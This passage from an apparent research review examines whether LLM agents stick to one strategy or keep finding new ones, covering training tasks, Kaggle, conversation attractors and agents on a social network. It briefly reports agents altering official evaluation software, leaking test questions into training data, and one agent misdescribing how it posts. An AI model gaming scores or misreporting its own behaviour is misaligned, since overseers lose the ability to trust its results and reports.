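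The 21 refusals aren't independent, because the team counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of 14 rounds. According to the journal, SFT had levelled off. The agent wrote an RL script but never ran it, and instead trained 14 versions with SFT. On AIME 2025, the agent was already using RL and ignored three suggestions to begin with some SFT, so a preference for SFT doesn't fully explain the pattern.

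This test makes it unlikely that agents stay with a strategy because they haven't been told about an alternative or have no record of the plateau. The evaluator was also Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so the same model could recommend a strategy in one role and not use it in another. A run can therefore show fewer strategies than the model can suggest.

#### More computing

When the agent reasoned for longer, it refined the strategy it already had rather than finding a different one. The runs with the aids used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as those without, and Lim and colleagues tracked how the scores rose as the tokens accumulated. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could be chance.

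That counts against the idea that agents will switch strategies if they work for longer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because the team didn't vary how long the model thought before each decision, and the runs with more tokens also had the journal, the library and the evaluator. A model that used a million tokens just to decide whether to abandon its approach might behave differently.

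#### A human decision

In the last test, on AIME 2025, a human reviewer chose the strategy for the agent. The agent first proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use SFT only briefly, to teach the answer format, and then move to RL. The agent revised its plan, found that the small model could already produce the right format, and skipped SFT altogether. It could carry out the other strategy and adapt it, but it then stayed with RL just as firmly. Its best scores came early, most later attempts scored zero, and it repeated some attempts that it had recorded as failures in its own journal.

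The team also took one completed run for each test, restarted it from a point partway through, and told the agent to switch to a named alternative strategy. This new branch had only the time left at that point in the original run. In another branch, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy but didn't suggest a different one.

| After the branching point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
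| Agent's own continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The gain was 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. On AIME 2025 it was two more correct answers, too few to mean much. When the agent was free to choose its method, it kept using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all three tests. On AIME 2025 it switched from training all the weights to training a few of them, which the team's scheme counts as a change of algorithm, but it did so only because an earlier job was still using the GPUs.

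These branches show that the agents still had time for a better approach and that a general reminder wasn't enough to make them take it. Lim and colleagues conclude that the missing step is deciding to reconsider a strategy, but this doesn't explain why agents fail to do so. An agent might not switch because it overrates its current method, because it expects the change to take too much time, or because recent logs draw its attention away from older questions. Lim and colleagues suggest the last explanation, but their experiments can't distinguish it from the other two.

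#### How much of the gap is strategy?

Lim and colleagues propose using branches like these to estimate how much of a run's shortfall comes from its strategy, V\* − V\*(s₁). But the difference between two branches can also reflect poor execution, since the agent's own continuation may fall well short of the best result its strategy allows.

The team's other results suggest that much of the 10.8-point gain on HumanEval may have been available through better execution of SFT, without switching to RL. In another HumanEval run with the same aids, the agent noted in its journal that SFT had levelled off at 102 to 103 of the 164 problems (62% to 63%), about the same as the 62.8% reached by the branch that switched. The run that the team picked for branching was also unusually weak. On GSM8K, the branch that switched reached 65.2%, while three other runs with the same aids averaged 77.3%.

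So switching worked better than what these particular agents went on to do, but the size of the strategy gap is still unknown. The authors acknowledge a similar limit. They chose the branching points and the alternatives after the runs had finished, and they claim only that a better route was reachable.

Agents can also keep to one strategy within each run while using a wider range of strategies across runs. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight agents working separately on the same research task settled into five different approaches and kept to them.

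### People and agents in the same competitions

Comparing agents with skilled people on the same task can help show whether agents switch strategies too rarely. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. Users can publish their code there with its saved versions, so researchers can see how a solution developed. The comparison covers 430 human histories and 207 agent histories from seven competitions.

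The agents used two scaffolds, both running the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-mini. Codex works on one solution in one folder, repeatedly editing and testing it. MLEvolve runs an evolutionary search, in which many candidate solutions branch off from earlier ones. Of the 207 agent histories, 189 are branches from only 13 MLEvolve searches, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The main comparisons of behaviour use ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve runs, each with a 12-hour limit.

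#### Changing direction

Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a pivot if it changed the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the method of checking results. People pivoted on 25% of their steps, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%.

Codex's pivot rate varied widely between runs. The six longest runs had between 64 and 1,017 steps, and Codex pivoted on 1.6% to 4.8% of those steps. In two runs of only seven and eight steps, it pivoted on more than half. Over all 1,695 steps the rate was 2.8%, close to the rate in the study by Lim and colleagues, although the two teams counted different kinds of change. In long runs, Codex appears to keep to one strategy more than its headline pivot rate of 9% indicates.

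MLEvolve, by contrast, changed direction more than twice as often as people did, but its results got worse about as often as they improved in the three steps after each change. When each of those steps was scored +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse, people averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve averaged −0.008.

The same model pivoted rarely in one scaffold and constantly in the other, which is evidence against lock-in being a property of the model. But MLEvolve hardly ever replaced one pretrained model with another. It typically changed layers, trained for longer or averaged several copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. Many of its pivots therefore probably led to solutions very similar to the one it already had, so they are not good evidence of a growing repertoire.

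#### Going back

People also returned to ideas they had dropped. A version counted as a return if it resembled an older version more closely than the one just before it, and something clearly different had come in between. Among the more successful competitors, 9.1% of eligible versions were returns, and 78% of these ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, whereas at those competitors' rate it would have returned about 60 times. MLEvolve had no returns in 344 eligible versions.

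An agent cycling through a fixed set of strategies would often return to earlier ones, so these results suggest that Codex was locked into one strategy. After 89% of its setbacks, Codex regained its earlier best score by continuing to adjust its current solution. The top human group recovered after 79% of theirs. Yan and colleagues think the agent lacks a searchable record of its own past work, although the journal in the other study provided something similar and did not lead to a change of strategy.

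The contrast is less certain when one counts runs instead of versions. About a third of the successful human histories contained a return, compared with one of the seven Codex runs. If Codex runs were as likely as human histories to contain a return, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing a return in at most one of seven runs. But a long Codex run has many more chances for a return than a typical human history, which has about 20 versions.

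MLEvolve's count of zero returns is partly due to the counting method. A tree search can go back to an old idea by starting a new branch from it. Yan and colleagues read each branch separately, from the first version to the last, so they wouldn't count this as a return. Most branches are also very short, with a median of five versions.

#### Broad labels and fine ones

As with product ideas, the choice of categories affects the result. When the team sorted edits into ten broad types, such as data, training and validation, Codex's mix of work was about as close to that of top competitors as different groups of people were to each other. From that comparison, a reader could conclude that Codex works like an expert.

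With 85 finer labels, the resemblance disappeared. For example, people and Codex both worked on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. People most often added a new model, while 78% of Codex's ensemble edits only changed the weights of existing models. In the human histories, adding or replacing a model raised the chance of improvement at the next version by 6.4 percentage points, while only changing the weights lowered it by 5.8 points. For Codex, neither kind of edit made a difference.

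#### Telling the agent how people work

Yan and colleagues turned their findings into a prompt of about a thousand tokens and gave it to Codex. The prompt included a warning against getting stuck in one kind of edit and instructions to build an ensemble early and use several families of models. It also included questions for the agent to ask itself, such as whether it had been stuck on the same type of task for three or more steps. The software repeated a reminder every 30 minutes.

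Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and the changes in the other two were within the noise. The agent also changed some of the habits that the prompt named. It adjusted ensemble weights about a fifth as often as before, and it began to make the small early edits that people favour.

The two largest gains call for some caution because the runs without the prompt had almost failed. In a contest to detect wrongly placed tubes in chest X-rays, the score rose from 0.545 to 0.877, where guessing scores 0.5. In a contest to predict credit-card defaults, it rose from 0.023 to 0.781. In these runs, the prompt may have helped the agent recover from an early mistake rather than helped a working agent find new strategies.

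The team also tested the reminders without the planning advice. In their table, this version beat the ordinary prompt in three competitions by more than their estimated noise, although they write that it did no better in any. The full prompt did better still in all three, so the advice seems to matter, but the reminders may also have helped.

Codex switched between types of work less often with the new prompt, even though it had explicit instructions to rotate between them. The main type of work changed from one version to the next on only 2.2% of steps, compared with 7.1% in earlier Codex runs and 13% to 14% for people. Codex followed specific advice about ensembles and validation much better than advice about when to move on.

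#### Are people a fair comparison?

The agents had 12 hours, while every human history spans at least three days and some last for weeks. People could also think between sessions, run private experiments and publish only the versions they chose. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the human record as a reference, not a controlled comparison. When they repeated their analysis with only the scored human versions, the differences in debugging, ensemble work and the overall mixture of edits remained.

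People could also learn from one another. In 21% of the human histories, at least one version was nearly identical to code in someone else's notebook, so some of the human pivots may have started with an idea another competitor had published. The agents were told not to read other people's solutions or search for approaches to the competition. A fairer test would give people and agents the same access to outside ideas.

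### Newer models and longer runs

Both studies rely on models that their makers have since surpassed. Yan and colleagues used a small model in both scaffolds. Lim and colleagues analysed runs from many models but tested their interventions only on Opus 4.6. They tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in preliminary runs but set them aside because the scores varied too much or the agents contaminated the training data with test questions. Results from six Fable 5 runs ranged from no gain to a HumanEval score of 54.3%, well above the unaided Opus 4.6 average. Some Fable 5 agents altered the official evaluation software.

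These are sensible reasons to exclude a model from a comparison of scores, but the exclusion leaves a gap in the evidence about strategies. A model whose results vary widely between runs might also vary more in its methods, and nobody has published its switch rate from these runs. An agent that cheats by giving up on training and editing the scoring program has also changed its approach completely, but the classification has no category for this because it counts only experiments that update weights. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, but it measures performance by test scores, which can't show whether an agent changed strategy.

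In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave a newer model, Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The agents tried several directions at first, but both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterward. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both ended with more than half of their credit unspent, so they still had money to try something else.

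The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found nearly all the same failures. Three runs on two questions are very few, and the researchers judged changes of approach by reading logs, without calculating a formal switch rate. Still, the similar results make it less likely that lock-in was peculiar to Opus 4.6 or to a ten-hour limit. The agent in the ten-week project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) also kept returning to the kinds of change that had recently worked.

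*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied agents built on GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B in ten Kaggle competitions, with up to ten complete solutions per run. A language model rated how much each solution differed from earlier ones in the same run, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human judges. Solutions became less novel over time for every agent, but also in the histories of human competitors. Once a competitor has a good approach, it makes sense to spend more effort improving it, so a decline in novelty alone doesn't establish lock-in.

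The same study compared the agents' solutions with hundreds or thousands of public notebooks for each competition. By that measure, the agents' solutions were more original than those of human medalists but scored lower.

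## Evidence that conversations and unguided runs settle into habits

Many models fell into recognisable patterns even when they had no score to improve. This happened when researchers had models rewrite their own text, talk to copies of themselves or do whatever they chose, and when researchers followed agents on a social network for weeks. An agent that trains a model or enters a Kaggle competition may stay with one method because it still seems to improve the score, but that can't explain the patterns in these settings. It is less clear whether a settled pattern in an agent's text also means that the agent has a fixed set of strategies.

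### Rewriting the same text

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time. In every round it produced ten candidates, and the software kept the most probable one. The team tested eight models on 1,000 English sentences and four of those models on Chinese sentences.

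The models soon alternated between two rewordings of a sentence, although many others were possible. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, the model called it a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority. In round 9, it went back to "safeguard" and "dominating", in almost the same words as in round 7.

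To detect such cycles, the team used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They scaled it so that d = 0 for identical texts and compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. For M rounds with texts T₁ to T_M, their measure is

τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2).

A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. On the English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B, one of the less repetitive models, scored 0.60. A high τ alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a model that returned its input unchanged would also score 1. But the team also compared every pair of rounds and found that the even rounds resembled one another, as did the odd rounds, and that the two groups differed.

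Wang and colleagues think this happens because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They found similar cycles when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal or translated it back and forth.

The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the team switched between four prompts or four models. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the team also showed the model its previous version and told it to produce something different from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

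They recommend choosing at random among the ten candidates. Choosing the least probable candidate also weakened the cycle, but the text lost more of its original meaning.

This setup is close to the closed run described earlier. A working agent receives tool results that can break such a pattern, and it usually has a better reason to change its approach than a model asked to rephrase a sentence. The three-step cycle may be more relevant to agents with memory, because it suggests that an agent could remember and avoid its last few attempts and still end up in a longer cycle.

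### Conversations between models

An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that LLM runs move towards from different starting points and then stay in. In a well-known example from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

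Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in two-agent debates using seven models, most of them small and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The debates covered 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. Each lasted 20 turns, with one agent supporting a position and the other opposing it. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play.

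An embedding model turned each message into a list of 384 numbers. From each list, the researchers subtracted the average for all messages on the same topic, which left only how the message differed from those others. They then followed the messages from turn to turn and compared where the conversations ended.

In self-play, the conversations began close together and drifted towards different regions for different models. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The regions corresponded to habits a reader could notice. Another language model scored the messages for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nemotron wrote forcefully but rarely disagreed, while Grok 4.1 had the most rebuttals and the least agreement.

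#### Model or topic?

Ko and Geiping describe the attractors as independent of topic, but their results support a weaker claim. They subtract the average for each topic before comparing messages, which removes much of the topic's influence. Even after this step, the final messages on different topics were more spread out than the first messages for five of the eight models in self-play, so these five were not moving towards a single endpoint. One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.5, had only ten-turn conversations with itself.

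Their separation score is also less informative than it seems. It takes the average squared distance between model A's final messages and those of the closest other model, B, and divides it by A's own spread, W(A), which is the average squared distance of A's messages from their centre. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation, and the eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But if D is the distance between the two centres, the average squared distance between the groups is always W(A) + W(B) + D². The score is therefore

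1 + [W(B) + D²] / W(A),

which is above 1 even if both groups have the same centre. The repeated runs and the trait scores are better evidence that the models have different habits.

#### Who influences whom

In mixed play, models usually moved towards their partners, but not equally. Let s_A and s_B be the points where models A and B end up in self-play, and m_A the point where A ends up when it talks to B. Ko and Geiping measure the pull on A as

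α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

α is 0 if A ends where it usually does and 1 if it moves all the way along the line to B's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and it influenced each of its five partners more than they influenced it, although the difference with Qwen was very small. Its partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, but the published table includes only its pairing with GPT-4o mini, so it may not be so easy to influence in general.

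The models also moved away from the line between their usual endpoints, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 times that line's length. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between conversations. Still, with a different partner, a model can end up somewhere it wouldn't reach with a copy of itself, and the conversation isn't just an average of the two models' separate habits.

The instructions may also influence these habits. Ko and Geiping told every agent that it was in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and should contribute thoughtful opinions. In February 2026, someone posted online a set of 30-turn conversations between copies of various models. A reader questioned whether the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had really used the plain system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because both copies seemed to know immediately that they were AIs talking to each other. If a different prompt had told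 them this, it could explain some of what looked like the model's own habits.

### Agents told to do what they want

In Szeider's experiment, the system prompt told agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want." They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied. Each run lasted ten cycles, and he sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
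|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one project run, o3 studied how ants find routes and then designed an algorithm based on a repellent scent. In one self-experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, so it revised its method to predict broader types of action. In one run, Opus went from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness and chaos theory.

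Three runs per model is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole table. If patterns were assigned to runs at random in the overall proportions of 7 to 4 to 7, at least three of the six models would each show a single pattern in all three runs only about 3% of the time.

The runs weren't completely unguided, however. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the operator's answers sometimes changed its direction. In the Opus run, the agent moved away from loose philosophical analogies after the operator challenged one of them. The software could also warn an agent when its plans became too similar from one cycle to the next, but it rarely did so in such short runs.

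Ten cycles are enough to show what a model tends to do first, but not whether GPT-5 would still be building projects after a thousand cycles, or whether Opus would run out of philosophical questions and turn to something else. Szeider notes that longer runs might develop differently.

### Weeks on a social network

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts, provides a longer record. Each agent has a human owner who sets it up and can change its instructions, source material or model. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected about 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents wrote between late January and mid-June 2026.

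Most agents wrote a few messages and stopped. The team therefore focused on 30,076 agents that had accounts at least 15 days old and had written at least ten messages at regular intervals, with no more than one gap of over a week. Even in this group, half wrote 20 messages or fewer, and only 7,646 were active in at least two calendar weeks.

#### Measuring an agent's variety

The team used an embedding model to turn each message into an arrow of length 1. For an agent that wrote n messages in a week, they defined its diversity as

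D = 1 − (nR² − 1) / (n − 1),

where R is the length of the average arrow. This is one minus the average similarity between pairs of messages, the measure that Terwiesch and colleagues used for pools of ideas. To see why, add up all n arrows. The sum has length nR, and its square, n²R², equals the total similarity over all n² ordered pairs. The n pairs that match a message with itself contribute n. Subtracting them and dividing by the remaining n(n − 1) pairs gives (nR² − 1)/(n − 1), the average similarity between different messages. If all the messages are identical, R = 1 and D = 0. If all the arrows are at right angles, R² = 1/n and D = 1.

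D averaged 0.49 among agents followed for eight weeks and 0.79 among comparable human Reddit users. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. The comparison between agents and people doesn't isolate the effect of being an AI, because the team didn't match them by topic or by how much they wrote. An agent that posts only about cybersecurity will have a lower D than a person who writes about football, politics and cooking.

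#### How much they narrowed

The change over time is more relevant to whether agents settle into habits. In a group of 1,793 agents, D fell by an average of 0.013 per week over the first four weeks. Among agents compared in the same calendar week, D was 0.010 lower for each additional week of age, so changes on the platform don't explain the decline. Reddit users showed no similar decline.

The agents' drop from the first week to the fourth is about 0.04, much less than the 0.30 gap between agents and people, so most of the gap was there from the start.

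Many agents didn't follow the average. D fell for 65% of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, but the fall was statistically significant for only 13%, and D rose significantly for 7%. There was even less sign that agents were becoming more like each other. The distance between an agent's messages and the most similar messages from other agents fell for 45% of agents, and significant increases were more common than significant decreases.

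The longer-term trend is also unclear. D rose for agents of all ages after early April, but the collection of posts became less complete at the same time, so the rise could be real or could come from the missing posts.

#### The agents that stayed varied

A minority of 3,818 agents, or 12.7%, ranked in the top fifth both for D and for distance from other agents. Only 365 of them had at least four weeks of data, and 294 of those showed no significant fall in rank on either measure. An agent can keep its rank while losing variety at the same rate as the others, so the 294 may not all have stayed as varied as they were.

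High ranks did tend to last, though. Lai and colleagues picked the 50 agents with the best combined ranks in odd-numbered weeks, and 84% of them were also in the top quarter on both measures in even-numbered weeks.

#### What their owners did

The team interviewed 11 owners, some with unusually varied agents and some with more typical ones. Owners in both groups noticed repetition, but they differed in how much it bothered them. One whose agent ranked near the top for D had discussed books, culture and personal experiences with it at length, and said, "I gave my agent a library card." Another broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance when it kept responding to the same things. An owner with a low-ranking agent used it for promotion and didn't much care what it wrote, as long as other agents approved and it didn't get flagged as spam.

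The survey covered 53 owners, out of 285 whom the team had contacted. All had agents that were more distinctive than the average agent on the network, so the survey can't compare distinctive agents with ordinary ones. It can compare owners whose agents had above-median and below-median values of D:

| | Higher D | Lower D |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent partly by its originality | 24 of 35 | 7 of 18 |
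| Changed the setup at least weekly | 24 of 35 | 11 of 18 |
| Latest change was to the model settings, tools or information sources | 13 of 33 | 1 of 17 |
| Latest change was to stored context, memory or reflection | 6 of 33 | 8 of 17 |

The two groups changed their agents about equally often, so what they changed seems to matter more than how often. But the groups were small and the researchers compared many answers, so at least one of the differences could easily be due to chance.

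The study is observational, so it can't establish that owners' choices, such as using broader material or a particular model, made their agents more varied. An owner might adjust an agent's memory because the agent is repetitive, which would reverse the apparent cause and effect. A narrow task would also lower D directly, and some owners may have written or edited posts themselves. Lai and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also found that in communities with more of the varied agents, everyone else's posts were slightly more diverse, but only two of their six estimates clearly differed from zero.

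Agents' accounts of their own habits don't resolve the uncertainty. The team asked owners to pass four questions to their agents, and one agent answered that it needed its owner's approval to post replies. The owner said that it posted automatically every three hours and that there was no approval step.

### Does a settled style mean a settled strategy?

There is a good case for counting conversational habits as habits of strategy when the agent's task is conversation. Ko and Geiping had agents debate and, after each turn, rate their agreement with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions whichever side they were supposed to defend. For a debating agent, that is a change in approach as well as tone, and an opponent could learn to expect it. Similarly, a model that always starts a project when left unguided will rarely reach strategies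 that belong to other kinds of activity.

Stylistic habits could also lead an agent to repeat strategies, because as its notes and messages become more alike, its context holds less varied material for developing new ones. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

An agent can keep the same style or subject while changing its methods, which is an argument against treating the two kinds of repetition as the same. In the run about ants, o3 researched the subject, invented an algorithm, analysed it mathematically, wrote a simulation and looked for bugs in its own code. Szeider counted all of this as one pattern, but someone studying strategies could count several. Likewise, an agent on Moltbook could keep writing similar messages on a narrow subject while trying several ways to persuade others.

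Conversely, one Moltbook agent may have used the same strategy in every post, yet it ranked higher for diversity than almost 99% of the others. The agent, which belonged to an investor, described a fixed recipe for its posts: a current event, a less obvious historical parallel, a philosophical idea and a closing question. It ranked high because the events and parallels kept changing.

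## Evidence that agents keep finding new strategies

People who expect agents to keep developing strategies argue that agents learn from their own attempts. A model starts a task knowing many methods but having no results. Its first attempt produces a fact that was in neither its training data nor its prompt, such as which part of a program runs slowly on this particular machine. That fact may justify a step that made no sense before. If the agent stores what worked and builds on it, then after a hundred attempts it is choosing its next step in a situation that nobody could have described at the start. On this view, agents that repeat a fixed set of strategies are failing to use their results, and an agent that does use them can reach approaches that no single prompt would produce.

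An early example is Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It writes and refines small programs for tasks and saves the ones that work in a growing library of skills. Later researchers took the idea into other settings. In *Agents of Change* (2025), Belle, Barnes and colleagues built agents that rewrite their own instructions or code between board games. In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues gave agents a long-term memory and let them act on the internet for about twelve weeks.

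However, an agent's library can grow without the agent developing new strategies. An agent could store a hundred programs for gathering different materials and still approach every task in the same way. To check for new strategies, an observer needs a record of what the agent tried and what happened.

### A shared record of experiments

The most detailed record of this kind comes from Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They had teams of agents improve three public programs for training AI models:

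- Parameter Golf: train a language model that fits in 16 MB, within ten minutes on eight GPUs. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.
- NanoChat-D12: train a small language model within 90 minutes. The score, called CORE, summarises the model's performance on language tests, and higher is better.
- CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as quickly as possible.

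Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had a speciality, such as model architecture, training data or hardware performance. In each session, an agent read a shared record of earlier attempts, including the failures and their causes. It then changed the program and submitted it as a trial. Separate software measured the result and added it to the record. No human chose the changes or repaired failed programs during the search.

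| Task | Starting score | Best score | Change | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| Airbench96 | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

Each session was a separate run, but the shared record let it start where the others had left off. The whole search is therefore a fair test of what one long run with good notes could do.

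The gain on Airbench96 came mostly from execution changes. The agents removed unnecessary accuracy checks, cut training from 45 passes through the data to 42, and raised the learning rate. In trial 60, the program took 25.17 seconds, but its accuracy of 95.96% was just below the requirement. In trial 70, an agent kept those settings but shortened the warm-up period at the start of training, and accuracy reached 96.01%. The agents learned from the near miss without needing a new strategy.

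#### One discovery, step by step

The search on NanoChat-D12 is a better example of one idea leading to another. In trial 7, the hardware specialist found a bottleneck in attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to others. Many of the model's 12 layers attended only to nearby tokens, which normally saves computation but on these GPUs forced the layers to use a slower routine. The agent made every layer attend to the full context so that all of them could use the faster routine. The score rose from 0.1618 to 0.1695.

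Training now finished well within the 90-minute limit, and the shared record showed the spare time. In trial 20, an agent used that time to train the model on more text, which raised the score to 0.2029. Further increases in trials 24 and 25 brought the score to 0.2241. In trial 156, an agent added a small learned adjustment to the probability of each token in the vocabulary, and the score reached 0.2244.

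The second idea depended on the first, because the extra text would have taken too long to process without the faster routine. The growth view predicts this kind of dependence. But faster attention and more training data are both standard techniques, and an agent in a fresh run might have proposed them together. Ning and colleagues didn't sample fresh runs to check this.

The discoveries also slowed down. More than 99% of the gain came in the first 25 trials. The other 175 trials produced a single improvement of 0.0003, which is small enough that it could be chance.

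#### Did new ideas keep appearing?

Parameter Golf is more informative about this because the search was much longer. Sixteen of its 36 improvements came in the first 200 trials and 20 in the next 700, so progress slowed but didn't stop. Some later changes went beyond tuning. The final program includes three changes to the model's structure that agents submitted in trials 245, 475 and 538.

In trial 587, an agent tried a technique called z-loss, which stops a model's raw output scores from growing too large. It applied z-loss only in the short updates the contest allows during testing. The score improved, but the program was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. In trial 596, an agent kept the idea and freed enough space to make the program valid.

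Ning and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' proposals were. Their software grouped proposals that shared enough of their wording. If a share pᵢ of the proposals falls into group i, the effective number of groups is

e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The effective number of groups is the number of equally large groups that would give the same spread. It rose from 134.8 after 200 trials to 439.6 after 900. The search therefore added about 0.67 effective groups per trial over the first 200 trials and 0.44 per trial over the next 700. It was saturating, but the rate was still far from zero at the end.

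However, two proposals to tune different settings could fall into different groups, so these groups aren't the same as strategies. The structural changes are better evidence that the agents kept finding new strategies, or at least ones they hadn't already tried in this search. The changes weren't new to the field, and Ning and colleagues say the agents combined and transferred known techniques.

#### What the record contributed

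To find out whether the shared record mattered, the team repeated the first 200 trials of Parameter Golf with three other setups:

| Setup | Best score | Improvements | Effective groups of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the record | 1.0731 | 16 | 134.8 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 | 121.7 |
| Ten agents with identical prompts | 1.0745 | 10 | 41.1 |
| One general agent | 1.0754 | 14 | 61.9 |

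Specialists without the record still saw the best program so far and its score, but not the earlier attempts. They found their last improvement in trial 75, and none of the next 125 trials improved on it. Their programs exceeded the testing time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for specialists who had the record.

This supports the claim that agents need stored results to build on earlier work, but it is much weaker evidence that those results give them new ideas. The specialists' proposals were only about 11% more varied with the record than without it, and their separate roles seem to have contributed far more variety. The record may still have led to different ideas rather than more of them, which a count of groups wouldn't show. The team also ran only one search per setup, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

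The agents had other help finding new approaches. The architecture specialist had instructions to look for structural changes rather than adjust a single number. The software warned specialists about ideas that had already failed, and the agents could search the web and a library of techniques from public entries. A new approach in the record may therefore have come from outside the model.

### Rewriting instructions between games

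Belle and colleagues studied a different kind of accumulation, in which an agent carries lessons from one game to the next. They used Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources, build settlements and cities, and buy cards that can earn points. The first to reach 10 points wins. The agents played two-player games against AlphaBeta, a conventional program that looks two moves ahead.

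In one version of the system, a second agent edited the player's prompt after each set of games, using the results, web searches and the game's own files. It did this ten times, and the player used each new prompt in five games on a small map. The player then used the best prompt in ten games on the full map. The researchers compared the best prompt with two fixed prompts, one that only described the state of the game and one that included strategic advice written by a person.

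| Average points | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game state | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Advice written by a person | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Prompt rewritten between games | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

The rewritten prompt raised Claude's score by 95%, GPT-4o's by 22% and Mistral's by 3% compared with the bare description. Claude still lost nine of its ten games, but it averaged 1.3 cities per game instead of 0.3 and earned the bonus for the largest army in eight games instead of two. Its points from cards rose from 0.6 to 1.9 per game. The new prompt therefore seems to have changed Claude's strategy, rather than just helping it make fewer mistakes.

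The experiment shows that the system found a better strategy than it started with, but not that it would keep finding more. Nobody counted the strategies in the ten prompts. It is also unclear how much the revisions depended on earlier games. The best of ten prompts written independently might have done just as well, and testing this would help separate learning from repeated sampling.

Another version of the system started with an empty file and rewrote the player's code. Its results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the best player that Claude wrote a score of 2.8 points in the main comparison but 6.1 in the detailed results. A player that moved at random scored 2.34. The settlements, cities and bonuses in the detailed results add up to 6.1, but the paper doesn't explain the lower figure. Belle and colleagues say this version struggled to do better than the simpler LLM agents.

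### Learning an opponent's habits

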